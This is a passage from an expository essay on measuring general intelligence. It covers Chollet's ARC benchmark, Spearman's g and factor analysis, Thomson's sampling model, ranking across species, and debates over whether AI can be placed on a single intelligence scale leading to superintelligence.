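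Almost every part of Chollet's definition has a counterpart in the design of the puzzles. The puzzles use no words, arrows or pictures of familiar things, since people have to learn what those mean. Each puzzle comes with only a few examples, which limits experience, and every puzzle is different, so a rule learned from one is little help with the next. Chollet kept 200 puzzles secret so that developers couldn't solve them first and program in the answers. Test-takers had three attempts at each answer, and only an exact match counted.

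Chollet reported that people could solve most of the puzzles without practice, and that at least one of three people with high IQs had solved each puzzle. That shows the puzzles are solvable, but three people are far too few to establish a human baseline. He admitted this, and also that he had not measured how much generalisation each puzzle required or shown that ARC scores predict success at anything else. He warned that some unintelligent shortcut might solve the puzzles.

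In 2019 no machine-learning method could make real progress on ARC. Systems later beat the first version by using much more computing power, as *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) recounts, and a harder version followed. The same paper warns that ARC may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle instead of general intelligence.

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, found evidence for a similar worry. Language models that scored higher on ARC were not necessarily preferred on LMArena, a site where users compare models' answers, and ARC scores didn't predict performance on practical tasks such as answering questions. Chollet could reply that practical tasks depend heavily on knowledge, which ARC leaves out on purpose. But he also predicted that a program with human-level results on ARC would be widely useful, and these findings count against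 that prediction.

Another problem is that the original ARC score, the share of puzzles solved, measures skill. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that systems with similar accuracy differed in efficiency by a factor of more than a thousand, so the score can miss what Chollet defines as intelligence. The third version, described in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), counts how many actions a system needs to solve an unfamiliar game-like environment and compares that number with people's. This is closer to Chollet's definition, but it doesn't penalize computing between actions. According to the AGI Society, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9% on this version, depending on the software around the model.

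### A hidden choice and a declared one

Oldenburg and colleagues place both definitions on the realist side of their spectrum, alongside the view that intelligence is one universal capacity. This suits Legg and Hutter, who use a weighted sum and so assume that success in one environment can make up for failure in another. It suits Chollet less well because, although he also adds up results from different tasks, he denies that there is one scale for all minds and says that two systems are comparable only if they share a scope and have similar priors.

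Both formulas give a total order once someone fixes the standard. Legg and Hutter's standard is the reference machine, which their formula doesn't show as a symbol. Chollet's standard is a list of tasks, values and priors that he says are human. His formula also uses Kolmogorov complexity, so it too depends on a reference machine and can't be computed exactly. ARC avoids both only because its scoring doesn't use the formula.

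Declaring the standard restricts which systems one can compare. Chollet says that systems with more built-in knowledge than people should not take a test like ARC. Today's language models have learned from an enormous amount of human writing before they are given their first puzzle. In his terms that learning counts as prior knowledge, so by his rule their scores are hard to compare with a person's. The universal formula has no such restriction and would assign a number to a language model, a person or an octopus.

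But other people can check a declared standard. If psychologists found that babies are not born with a sense of number, Chollet would have to change his list, and he says the test should change as knowledge of human priors improves. No comparable experiment could show that Legg and Hutter had chosen the wrong reference machine. People could object only that it ranked agents in an order they found strange.

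## Spearman's general factor: one number for human intelligence

Legg and Hutter's formula and Chollet's formula require someone to decide how much each task counts. Psychologists who compare people can instead calculate those weights from the test scores. The method grew out of work by the British psychologist Charles Spearman, who wanted to know whether people who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others.

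In *General Intelligence*, Spearman (1904) compared children's class rankings with their musical ability and with how finely they could tell two tones apart. The table gives the correlations for one preparatory school. A correlation of 1 means that two measures rise together perfectly, 0 means that they don't tend to rise or fall together, and a negative value means that one tends to fall as the other rises.

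| | Classics | French | English | Mathematics | Pitch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.83 | | | | |
| English | 0.78 | 0.67 | | | |
| Mathematics | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.64 | | |
| Pitch | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.45 | |
| Music | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.40 |

All fifteen correlations are positive. Psychologists call this pattern the positive manifold and have since found it in many other sets of mental tests. The pattern still allows many individual exceptions. Spearman mentions, for example, that the best musician in the school was far from the top intellectually.

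He explained this by proposing that all these activities depend on a "common fundamental Function", which he later called g, and that each also depends on an ability of its own. An activity's correlation with g is called its loading. If he was right, the correlation between two activities should equal the product of their loadings. A later calculation from his table gives loadings of 0.96 for classics, 0.80 for English, 0.75 for mathematics and 0.65 for music. The predicted correlation between classics and music is therefore 0.96 × 0.65 = 0.62, and the correlation in the table is 0.63. For English and mathematics, the predicted correlation is 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.60, and the correlation in the table is 0.64.

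Spearman also worked out how to correct for imprecise measurement, which makes correlations look weaker than they are. He divided the observed correlation by the square root of the product of two other correlations, each between one measure and a repeat of it. To check this, he had a man and a woman shoot at the same series of numbered bands on a target. The numbers they hit correlated at only 0.52. The man's repeated attempts correlated with one another at 0.74 and the woman's at 0.36, so the corrected correlation is 0.52 ÷ √(0.74 × 0.36), or about 1, which is correct because they had aimed at the same bands.

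At a village school, the same correction raised the correlation between intelligence and sensory discrimination from 0.38 to about 1. Spearman concluded that the factor common to the various forms of intelligence is the same as the factor common to the senses. This is less dramatic than it sounds, because the senses had little in common. The children's results for sight, hearing and touch correlated with one another at only 0.25. His main result on pitch came from 22 pupils, and he admitted that his general law needed far more evidence.

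### How to extract a general factor

Suppose many people take five tests and every pair of tests correlates at 0.5. To make the tests comparable, a statistician rescales the scores on each one so that their average is 0 and their variance, which measures how widely they spread, is 1. The five tests then have a total variance of 5.

Principal component analysis, the simplest method, finds the weighted sum of the scores on which people differ most, with the rule that the squares of the weights add up to 1. Here the tests are all alike, so each gets the same weight, 1/√5. The plain sum of the five scores has a variance of 5 from the tests themselves plus 0.5 for each of the 20 ways of pairing one test with another, which makes 15. The weights divide that by 5, leaving 3. The first component therefore carries 3/5 of the total variance:

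(1 + 4 × 0.5) / 5 = 60%

The other four components account for 10% each. If the correlations were 0.2 instead of 0.5, the first component's share would be 36%. With no correlation, it would still be 20%, because five unrelated tests each contribute a fifth.

The figure also depends on the method. Factor analysis, which is closely related to principal component analysis, is designed to count only the variance that the tests share. In this example, it would give every test a loading of √0.5, or about 0.71, and the general factor would account for 50% of the total variance instead of 60%.

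*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that g usually explains 40 to 60% of the variation in scores on real intelligence tests. The rest comes from narrower abilities and chance, so even a perfect measure of g would leave much about a person's results unexplained.

A general factor would not be worth much if every set of tests produced a different one, but the choice of tests seems to hardly matter as long as they are varied. Johnson, Bouchard and colleagues (2004), in *Just one g*, compared the factors from three batteries of tests that the same people had taken, and found them completely correlated. A follow-up, *Still just 1 g* (2008), used five batteries and 500 Dutch seamen. The factors correlated at 0.95 or more, except in comparisons with the Cattell Culture Fair Test, which consists of four very similar kinds of puzzle. The lowest of those correlations was 0.77.

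The factor also predicts school achievement, job performance, income, health and longevity, according to *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*. These predictions describe tendencies across large groups. A correlation of 0.3 with job performance, for example, would account for only 9% of the variation in performance between workers. That could be useful to an employer with thousands of applicants, but it would be a poor guide to how well any one of them would do the job.

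### A summary of scores or a cause of them

Krakauer distinguishes psychometric g, a statistical summary of test scores, from psychological g, which would be a single capacity that causes people to score as they do. Spearman later suggested that this capacity was "mental energy", and the psychologist Arthur Jensen suggested that it was the speed or efficiency of the brain. Hardly anyone disputes that psychometric g exists, but people disagree about whether a psychological g underlies it.

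Cosma Shalizi (2007), in *g, a Statistical Myth*, points out that whenever a set of measures all correlate positively, the algebra guarantees a general factor that correlates positively with each of them. He generated a thousand random tables of positive correlations between five imaginary tests, and a single factor accounted for 47% of the variance on average. Finding a factor that explains the usual share of the variance in human test scores is therefore not evidence that the scores have a single cause.

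He also gives the example of cars. The leading factor in a set of measurements of different models correlates positively with price, weight, engine size and almost everything else, but negatively with fuel economy. This factor amounts to how big the car is, but no single part of a car causes it to be long, heavy and expensive.

The algebra doesn't make g trivial, though, because it doesn't explain why the correlations are positive. People who are better at mathematics tend to be better at languages too, even though skill at one could have come with weakness at the other. This is an empirical finding about people, even if factor analysis only restates it.

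Some of the agreement between tests may come from how psychologists choose them. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) describes a long-standing complaint that researchers can validate an intelligence test only by comparing it with other intelligence tests. *g versus c* reports that real tables of correlations contain low, zero and negative values, and suggests that the items responsible may simply be bad ones to remove from later versions of a test. There can be good reasons to remove them, but repeatedly removing what doesn't fit strengthens the general factor. When Shalizi dropped the weakest of the five variables in one of his random examples, the factor's share rose from 56% to 68%. The complaint is weaker against the tests' link with health or job performance, because nobody selected those outcomes for their agreement with the tests.

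Prediction doesn't establish a cause either. Shalizi imagines a score that combines IQ, physical fitness and good looks. It might predict success in life better than IQ alone, but nobody would think it measured a single property of a person.

### Thomson's dice

The British psychologist Godfrey Thomson had shown long before how a general factor can appear even when no single cause produces it. He started from an experiment in which someone throws a handful of dice, notes the total, then rethrows half of them and totals all the dice again. Over many repetitions, the first and second totals correlate at 0.5 because they share half their dice.

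Thomson (1916), in *A Hierarchy without a General Factor*, used dice to imitate ten mental tests. Of the 145 dice, 109 counted towards one test each and 36 counted towards several. He and his students threw the whole set 36 times, once for each boy in an imaginary class. Spearman's own criterion then indicated a general factor, although no die counted towards more than five of the ten tests. Thomson calculated that it would take more than a thousand boys to distinguish these results from those of a real general factor.

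Spearman objected that Thomson had arranged the dice on purpose. Later versions of the model leave the arrangement to chance and are easier to work through. Suppose the mind contains 1,000 small, independent abilities, so that strength in one doesn't predict strength in any other. Each test draws on a random 500 of them, and a person's score is the sum of their strengths in those 500.

- Two tests will share about 250 abilities, since half of the 500 that one test uses will also be in the other.
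- If each ability has a variance of 1, each test has a variance of 500, and the shared abilities give the two tests a covariance (the part of their variance that they have in common) of 250.
- The correlation is 250/500 = 0.5.

Five such tests would produce the table of correlations in the worked example, and the first component would explain about 60% of the variance. With ten tests, only about one of the thousand abilities would be used in all of them (1,000 ÷ 2^10). Shalizi ran a simulation with 11 tests and 2,766 independent abilities and found a factor that explained 48% of the variance, though the average over a thousand repetitions was 29%.

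Tredoux (2025), in *A Gaggle of g's*, argues that Thomson divided g into parts without eliminating it, because an ability that can help with any test is already a small unit of general ability. He also objects that Thomson never explained how a mind would apply hundreds of these units to one problem.

Tredoux has a point about what the factor measures. In the example, a person's total across all 1,000 abilities correlates with each test at √0.5, or about 0.71, which is exactly the loading that factor analysis gave. The total is a real quantity, and it is reasonable to say that someone with a higher total has more ability overall. But the total is not a mechanism that produces the scores, just as a country's economic output is not what makes its farms and factories productive. The difference would matter to anyone hoping to raise intelligence, because if g is one mechanism, improving it should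 improve every score, whereas in Thomson's model there is no single thing to improve.

Thomson wrote that the mathematics left open whether general ability exists. That question is still open. Bartholomew, Allerhand and Deary (2013) conclude in *Measuring mental capacity* that modern versions of the two models are statistically indistinguishable, although they imply very different things about the brain. Brain injuries often damage one ability and spare others, which is hard to reconcile with a single mechanism or with Thomson's simplest model, in which any test can draw on any part of the mind.

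Two newer theories are meant to be more realistic. According to mutualism, abilities start out separate and help one another grow. For example, a child who reads well learns more words, which makes it easier to follow a mathematics lesson. Process overlap theory, which *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* treats as a new version of Thomson's idea, holds that most tests require the same general processes for controlling attention, along with more specialised ones. On either theory, people's scores correlate and g is a fair summary of them, but no single general ability causes the correlations.

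### The critics of g and the hierarchy that followed

Spearman's original theory was that performance on each test depends only on a general factor, g, and an ability specific to that test. This turned out to be wrong, because in larger sets of tests, some tests, such as verbal ones, correlate more strongly with each other than g alone would predict.

In the 1930s the American psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed seven "primary mental abilities" instead, among them verbal comprehension, memory and skill with numbers. He thought that a general factor was merely an average of whatever abilities a particular set of tests required. But his own tests of the separate abilities still correlated with one another, so researchers could extract a general factor from them too. The close agreement between general factors from different test batteries is also evidence against his view.

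The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould made a more basic objection in his 1981 book *The Mismeasure of Man*. He accused believers in g of reification, which means treating an abstraction as a thing. He also pointed out that the mathematics allows more than one description of the same scores. A statistician can describe people's scores on verbal and mathematical tests equally well with a general factor and a contrast between the two groups of tests, or with a verbal factor and a mathematical factor. Defenders reply that if the verbal and mathematical factors are themselves correlated, as they generally are, a general factor can be derived from that correlation. This answers the point about alternative descriptions but not the charge of reification, which is valid against anyone who infers a thing in the brain from the statistics alone.

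Howard Gardner's 1983 theory of multiple intelligences is the alternative to a general factor best known outside psychology. Gardner argued that there are several largely independent intelligences, including linguistic, logical-mathematical, spatial, musical, bodily and interpersonal ones. In 2006 the psychologists Beth Visser, Michael Ashton and Philip Vernon tested this by giving 200 adults two tests for each of the eight intelligences then on his list. They found a large general factor, and the linguistic, logical, spatial, naturalistic and interpersonal tests loaded on it substantially, while the musical and bodily tests did so less.

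Gardner responds to such results by arguing that most tests require language and logic, whatever they are supposed to measure. His critics reply that even reaction times, which require hardly any language, correlate with scores on the other tests. The evidence is against him on the abilities that most people would call intellectual. His view holds up better for music and movement, but the disagreement there is partly about whether to call a dancer's skill an intelligence or a talent, which correlations cannot settle.

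Most psychologists now use a compromise called Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which arranges abilities in three levels. The bottom level contains dozens of narrow abilities, such as vocabulary or rotating a shape in the mind. The middle level contains broad abilities, including fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems), crystallised knowledge (what a person has learned), visual processing and speed. The top level is g, which summarises the correlations between the broad abilities. The theory rests largely on John Carroll's 1993 survey, which reanalysed more than 400 data sets.

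The people the Cattell–Horn–Carroll model is named after disagreed about its top level. Raymond Cattell and John Horn, who developed the distinction between fluid and crystallised intelligence, thought it was a mistake to place a general ability above the two. Johnson and Bouchard (2005) reply that Cattell and Horn objected mainly because they expected different test batteries to yield different general factors, which did not happen.

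The middle level is often more informative than the top one. Fluid reasoning tends to peak around age 20 and then decline slowly, while crystallised knowledge holds steady or grows through adulthood. A student and her grandmother could therefore have the same overall score even though the student reasons better and the grandmother knows more.

### How well one number ranks people

People's abilities correlate strongly enough that most reasonable ways of weighting tests rank people in nearly the same order. For example, if five equally weighted tests correlate at 0.5 with each other and their scores follow a bell curve, tripling the weight of one test changes the order of only about 7% of pairs of people. If the tests were uncorrelated, it would change the order of about 17%.

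Ranking by dominance works much less well. In the same example, one of two randomly chosen people beats the other on all five tests a third of the time. If the tests were uncorrelated, this would happen one time in sixteen. The order of the other two-thirds of pairs depends on how the tests are weighted. With ten tests, dominance can rank only about 18% of pairs.

An IQ score describes a person's position relative to other people, not an amount of intelligence. Test makers set the average at 100 and one standard deviation, a measure of how spread out scores are, at 15 points. This method doesn't establish that the difference in intelligence between 100 and 115 is as large as the difference between 115 and 130.

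### Ranking other species

People ranked animals by intelligence long before anyone tested them. Aristotle arranged living things from lower to higher, and medieval scholars extended this order into the *scala naturae*, or ladder of nature, with plants near the bottom and humans just below the angels. The theory of evolution should have ended this way of ranking animals, but it persisted. In a 1969 article, the psychologists William Hodos and C. B. G. Campbell complained that their colleagues still compared fish, rats, cats and monkeys as if these were successive stages on the way to humans.

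Living fish are not the ancestors of rats. The two lineages branched from a common ancestor and have been evolving separately for equally long, so a fish's performance can't be treated as an early version of a rat's. Hodos and Campbell's argument leaves open whether species can be ranked by ability, but such a ranking would have to come from tests rather than ancestry.

Researchers have looked for a general factor within other species by giving many animals of one species several tasks each. In a 2017 review, Judith Burkart, Michèle Schubiger and Carel van Schaik found that the evidence for rodents and primates was consistent with general intelligence, but that researchers still had to show the factor reflected reasoning rather than, say, boldness or motivation. Studies of mice have attributed around 55% of the differences between individuals to such a factor. A later statistical review of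 many animal studies found weaker evidence, with an average correlation between tasks of only 0.18. With five tasks, that correlation would mean the first component accounted for 34% of the variance, compared with 20% if the tasks were uncorrelated.

Even if every species had a strong general factor, that would not put the species on one scale. A mouse one standard deviation above the mouse average would score 115 on a mouse IQ test, while a person one standard deviation below the human average would score 85 on a human one. The higher score would not mean that the mouse is more intelligent, because each score is relative to the average of the individual's own species.

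A common test would not solve the problem by itself, because a general factor reflects only differences among members of a population. Almost every person learns a language, so the ability to learn one at all contributes almost nothing to g in people, although it is among the largest differences between people and mice. The strength of the factor can vary even within one species. In 2009 the psychologist Elliot Tucker-Drob estimated that a general factor accounted for about 75% of the variation in abilities among adults with very low IQs and about 30% among those with very high ones. The general factors that researchers such as Krakauer extract from AI systems' test scores likewise depend on which systems are tested.

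Some researchers have compared whole species. In one analysis of primates, a general factor accounted for 47% of the differences between species, which supports a rough ranking of primates on the abilities included. Extending the ranking much further seems harder. Clark's nutcracker, a North American bird, hides tens of thousands of seeds in thousands of places each autumn and finds many of them months later. Most people could not do this, but they are far better than the bird at arithmetic. A ranking based on both tasks would need a weight for each, and correlations among people or among nutcrackers can't provide those weights.

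## The diagram that runs from narrow AI through human level to superintelligence

One familiar diagram ranks the intelligence of animals, people and machines on a single line. A mouse is near the left end, followed by a chimpanzee, an unintelligent person (usually labelled "village idiot") and Albert Einstein. AI starts on the left and moves right until it is far past Einstein. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used a line of this kind in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Other versions put intelligence on the vertical axis and time on the horizontal axis, so AI's progress becomes a curve that crosses a mark for human level.

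The ideas behind the diagram are older than Bostrom's book. In 1965, the statistician I. J. Good wrote that a machine far better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, and could set off an "intelligence explosion". In 2005, the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil predicted that narrow AI, which does one kind of task, would gradually broaden as engineers combined different methods. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) collect such passages in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* before criticising them. In one, Bostrom describes AI rising from far below the human baseline to roughly match one person, then all of humanity combined, and finally reaching "strong superintelligence".

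People usually draw the diagram to argue that the gap between a dull person and a genius, which looks enormous to other people, is tiny on the full scale of intelligence. If that is right, AI could spend decades below every human and then pass everyone in a short time. The essay *Does It Matter That Intelligence Isn't One-Dimensional?* takes this possibility seriously and describes AI jumping from below the village idiot to far above Einstein before anyone realises what has happened. The diagram also makes it seem arbitrary to assume that progress will stop at Einstein's level.

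A chess program sits below people on this line even though it beats them at chess, because it can do only one thing. Anyone who draws the line this way has chosen to count breadth for more than skill.

### Three claims in one picture

The diagram combines three claims:

- intelligence is one quantity, so any two minds either have equal amounts or one has more;
- AI passes through a human-like stage, when its abilities resemble an ordinary person's;
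- AI ends up far ahead of people.

These claims are easy to confuse, but the last can be true when the other two are false. Suppose a typical person scores 50 on each of two tests, and a machine takes the same tests in four different years.

| Year | First test | Second test | Average | Compared with the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 0 | 20 | Worse on both |
| 2 | 90 | 10 | 50 | Same average, but a very different pattern |
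| 3 | 95 | 45 | 70 | Much better on one, slightly worse on the other |
| 4 | 99 | 80 | 89.5 | Better on both |

The machine ends up well ahead on both tests without ever resembling the person. In year 2 its average equals the person's, but an employer who gave it a person's job would soon notice the difference. When it draws level depends on how much each test counts. If the second test counts for four-fifths of the total, the machine has only 26 points in year 2 and overtakes the person by year 3, with 55. But with any positive weights, it is behind in year 1 and ahead in year 4.

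Chilson and Schwitzgebel make a similar point using the example of climbing a mountain. Every hiker who reaches the summit has passed the three-quarter mark, but not necessarily on the same path. So even if intelligence were one quantity, AI could reach the human amount without a human pattern of abilities. They also deny that intelligence has a well-defined summit or three-quarter mark.

### Whether "smarter than humans" means anything

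The technology writer Kevin Kelly attacked the diagram in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (The Technium, 2017). He compares it to the ladder of nature, which Hodos and Campbell had criticised in psychology. If intelligence were one dimension, he writes, we should be able to rank a parrot, an octopus, a squirrel and a gorilla from least to most intelligent, but nobody has evidence for such an order. A squirrel remembers where it put several thousand acorns, which no person could do. Kelly compares minds to pieces of music, which differ in melody and tempo as well as loudness, and concludes that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept.

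Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, replied in Princeton CITP's *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence* that one mind could be more intelligent than another by being superior in every dimension. He compares this to playing center field in baseball, which takes several skills, including running, throwing and hitting. Felten says every major league center fielder is far better at it than he is, because each is far better at every one of those skills.

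This is ranking by dominance, and it refutes Kelly's inference. "Smarter than humans" has a clear meaning when a machine is better than humans at everything, however many dimensions intelligence has. Kelly predicts that no single entity will outdo people at everything they do, which would make no sense as a prediction if the comparison had no meaning. A commenter on Felten's post noticed a weakness, though. Everybody knows which skills a center fielder needs because the rules of baseball determine them, but there is no agreed list of skills for intelligence.

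On April 1, 2017, Garfinkel, Brundage and colleagues parodied arguments like Kelly's in *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines*, which offers seven proofs that no machine could ever be larger than a human. One is that "human-level largeness" is meaningless, since it might refer to height, weight, volume or "the logarithm of girth multiplied by the square of height". Any machine will therefore be larger than people on some measures and smaller on others. Another is that people can stand on chairs, so human size has no upper limit. They concede in a footnote that lamp posts already seem to exceed human size "in narrow dimensions".

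The joke works because a container ship is larger than a person on every measure anyone would use, so there is no need to choose one. It shows that a quantity can have clear cases without a single definition, but not that intelligence is enough like size for such cases to arise between AI and people. Height, weight and volume usually rise together, and only an odd object such as a fishing line is much longer than a person but much lighter. Evidence is needed to determine whether AI's abilities rise together in the same way.

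Kelly also argues that trade-offs in engineering count against AI ending up far ahead of people, because a mind that does everything will do nothing as well as a specialised one. He adds that after two hundred years of industry, no single machine beats an average person at every physical task. That comparison is a fair warning, but the trade-off doesn't rule out AI getting far ahead, since a general system only has to outperform people, not every specialised machine. A phone takes worse pictures than a professional camera, but it still keeps time and does arithmetic better than any person. A general AI system can also use specialised programs, as people do.

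He had a better case when he asked for evidence that intelligence was growing exponentially, because a curve needs a quantity on its vertical axis. Kurzweil answered that exponential improvements in computing were needed to add each new level of ability, so the levels themselves would rise only steadily. One measured quantity is now growing exponentially. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the research group METR found that the length of the tasks leading models could complete doubled every four months. METR measures a task's length by how long people take to do it, so the curve has a proper axis in hours of human work, but those hours don't measure amounts of intelligence.

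### Savant systems and strange intelligence

The philosopher Susan Schneider thinks that chatbots may never go through a human-like stage. On what she calls the standard view, AGI requires a machine whose behaviour on ordinary mental tasks is indistinguishable from a normal person's. Chatbots already have some skills far beyond any person's and lack others that most adults have, so to match a person, their makers would have to "dumb down" the strong skills as well as repair the weak ones. She calls these chatbots "savant systems" and warns that anyone who waits for AI to become human-like before worrying about superintelligence could be caught off guard.

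A reader of the diagram might expect a visible period in which machines are roughly our equals. But if Schneider is right, AI could already be dangerous in some respects while it still fails at things a child can do.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel agree with her about that but take issue with the word "savant", which has a history as a stereotype of autistic people. They prefer "strange intelligence", as opposed to the "familiar intelligence" of a mind that resembles ours. They also go further than Schneider and argue that intelligence is not one quantity in the first place. Their argument can be set out in steps:

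1. Intelligence is the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. It is more general the wider the range of goals and environments.
2. There are a great many kinds of goals and environments, and a system can do well with some and badly with others.
3. No way of listing and weighting these kinds is the uniquely correct one.
4. Ability with one kind often predicts ability with another only weakly, so equally plausible lists and weights can give very different totals.
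5. Therefore, any single number for general intelligence depends on an arbitrary choice and throws away a great deal of information.

Leike and Hutter's proofs about the universal formula support the claim that no weighting is uniquely correct. The claim that abilities are only weakly correlated is less secure. For people, Chilson and Schwitzgebel rely partly on Howard Gardner's theory of separate intelligences, which did badly when psychologists tested it on the abilities most people would call intellectual. Their case is stronger for comparisons between species, or between people and machines. Researchers have to measure how strongly AI systems' abilities are correlated, and if the correlations turned out to be strong, a single number would lose much less information than Chilson and Schwitzgebel suppose.

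They also make three complaints about using "human level" as a mark on the line.

People's view of what counts as a peak of human intellect shifts. They once included mastery of chess, then reclassified it after machines mastered it. This is another example of the AI effect, and it is stronger evidence about changing opinions than about whether a scale exists.

A single scale of intelligence is vague, because someone has to decide how far strengths in some areas make up for weaknesses in others. If one way of weighing them, Model X, gives a system an intelligence of 3.56, they write, there will always be a roughly equally plausible Model Y that gives a very different result. This seems right about the number but not always about the order, since a system that is better than another in every area ranks above it on any plausible model.

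Finally, they call it arguably unprincipled. Apes presumably have general intelligence too, so they could also serve as the standard, and people lack some abilities, such as sensing electric fields in water or working out a hundred digits of pi in their heads. One answer is that people have an obvious reason to compare machines with themselves, since they want to know which jobs machines can do and whether people could stay in control of them. But that makes "human level" a mark that matters to us rather than a natural point on a scale of all minds.

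Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to be the strangest intelligence people have met. Even an octopus, whose mind is less familiar to us than a dog's, has to find food and a mate. AI has a different structure and did not evolve under those pressures. They use this difference to explain why an image classifier (a program that labels pictures) can be right about thousands of photographs and then confuse a strawberry with a toy poodle. They don't accept such mistakes as proof that the program has learned nothing real, as critics have claimed, because people fall for optical illusions and nobody concludes that people lack general intelligence. Likewise, they argue that a high score on an IQ test doesn't show that a language model has the broad abilities that usually go with such a score in people.

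Their forecast is more open to doubt. They think people will probably keep some advantages for as long as AI is built differently from brains, and that a savant-like system is therefore much more likely than one that surpasses people in virtually everything. A different design is a good reason to expect different strengths and weaknesses, but not to expect the machine's weakest abilities to stay below the human level. In year 4 of the example with two tests, the machine's abilities are still uneven, but both are above the person's.

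### LeCun, Hassabis and the generality of people

The diagram treats people as the model of general intelligence. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was then leaving Meta, disputed this in December 2025. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports his argument that people only seem general to themselves, and that they are bad at chess, for example, because they can't hold enough possible moves in memory. In a talk reported by Columbia Engineering, he said we have this illusion because we can only consider problems we can imagine.

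Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, answered that LeCun was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence". He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree, but argued that brains and large AI models are approximately Turing machines, so they could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He also found it remarkable that people invented chess, science and the Boeing 747 with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

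LeCun and Hassabis disagree partly about what "general" means. LeCun is talking about how well people perform across all possible tasks, and Hassabis about how much they could learn. Hassabis's appeal to Turing machines is the weaker part of his reply, because an office computer from 1990 could also compute anything computable with unlimited time and memory, and nobody called it generally intelligent. Kelly had already objected that such arguments ignore time, which is always limited for real minds. Hassabis's point about aeroplanes is stronger because it concerns what people have done. Evolution did not prepare anyone for aerodynamics, yet people built aeroplanes, so human abilities must extend well beyond the tasks that shaped them.

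Neither man's position depends on intelligence being one quantity. LeCun thinks human intelligence is specialised, but he also thinks machines can reach its level. Hassabis was defending the idea of general intelligence, not claiming that machines had it. A month later he said at Davos that current systems were "nowhere near" human-level AGI, according to Fortune (2026).

### A large gap without a single scale

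Some of the people most worried about superintelligence also reject the idea that intelligence lies on a single line. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want AI companies to stop trying to build superintelligence, answer "No" to the title question of *Is "intelligence" a simple scalar quantity?*, from If Anyone Builds It. They argue that this makes little difference. Animal intelligence isn't a single quantity either, but humans are still far enough ahead of chimpanzees to have been to the moon, and a similar gap could open between AI and humans. They add that AI may well meet limits and bottlenecks, but they see no reason for those limits to be close to human ability.

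The comparison with chimpanzees also shows that one species can be far ahead of another without being better at everything. A commenter under the forum post *Let's stop making "Intelligence scale" graphs with humans and AI* points out that a chimpanzee is probably better than most people at picking a safe route through the treetops. That skill has done little to close the gap between chimpanzees and humans. *Does It Matter That Intelligence Isn't One-Dimensional?* uses the same comparison. It defines AGI as the point at which nobody can find a way in which AI is less capable than people, then concedes that people don't beat chimpanzees on every point and appeals instead to the human power to reshape the world.

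That is a sensible retreat, but it changes the subject from intelligence to power. A concern about who controls the future justifies giving planning, persuasion and engineering a lot of weight and climbing routes almost none. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran, whom the essay credits with helping to shape its argument, expects AI always to have some weaknesses that look stupid to us. He thinks capable systems will mostly learn to work around them, as people turn on the light before entering a dark room, but may still fail when they attempt something very big.

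| | Intelligence is one quantity | AI passes through a human-like stage | AI ends up far ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kelly | Rejects | Rejects | Calls it meaningless, and doubts that one system will do everything better |
| Felten | Leaves open | Expects AI to overtake people skill by skill if its abilities stay separate | Almost certain |
| Garfinkel and colleagues | Treat as beside the point | Don't address | Defend as possible |
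| Schneider | May reject | Rejects | Accepts as possible |
| Chilson and Schwitzgebel | Reject | Reject | Expect it for many abilities, but probably not for virtually all |
| LeCun | Denies that even people have general intelligence | Doesn't address | Thinks at least human level is possible |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Reject | Don't address | Defend as possible |

Nobody in the table defends the claim that intelligence is one quantity. Much of the argument over the diagram is not a disagreement, because the critics mostly attack that claim and the human-like stage, while the people they are answering mostly care about whether AI ends up far ahead of humans.

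The diagram may still be a fair simplification of a trend. One commenter on the forum post accepts that a single line describes today's uneven models badly, but expects AI to go from worse than people at almost everything to better at almost everything in less than five years. This defence depends on the uneven period being that short, since five years would hardly show on a graph that covers a century.

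### The order in which abilities arrived

AI has progressed in almost the reverse of the order the diagram implies, which would have it match animals first, then children, then experts. In the 1980s the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was comparatively easy to make computers perform adult feats such as playing checkers, and very hard to give them the perception and movement of a one-year-old. LeCun similarly says that computers could do calculus decades ago, while robots still can't do what any cat can. Moravec's explanation was that seeing and moving had evolved over hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning had evolved only very recently. The older skills feel easy to people only because they don't notice the mental work involved.

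Language models have unusual profiles too. In 2024 Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding researchers, coined "jagged intelligence" for systems that do some things extremely well and fail badly at others, with no obvious way to tell which is which. The Indian Express' *How 'jagged intelligence' can reframe the AI debate* recounts that he contrasted this with people, whose abilities are correlated and improve together from birth to adulthood.

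In *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review, 2026), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell writes that someone who is good at one skill is usually good at similar ones, but that this doesn't hold for AI. Her example comes from researchers at Apple, who added irrelevant details to school arithmetic problems. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are rather small. The small kiwis still count, so the answer is 190. All the models they tested did substantially worse when such details were added.

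This undermines the diagram more than a contrast between chess and cooking would, because both versions of the problem require the same arithmetic. It also affects tests psychologists designed for people. Mitchell points out that such tests rely on unstated assumptions, for instance that the test-taker hasn't memorised large parts of the internet.

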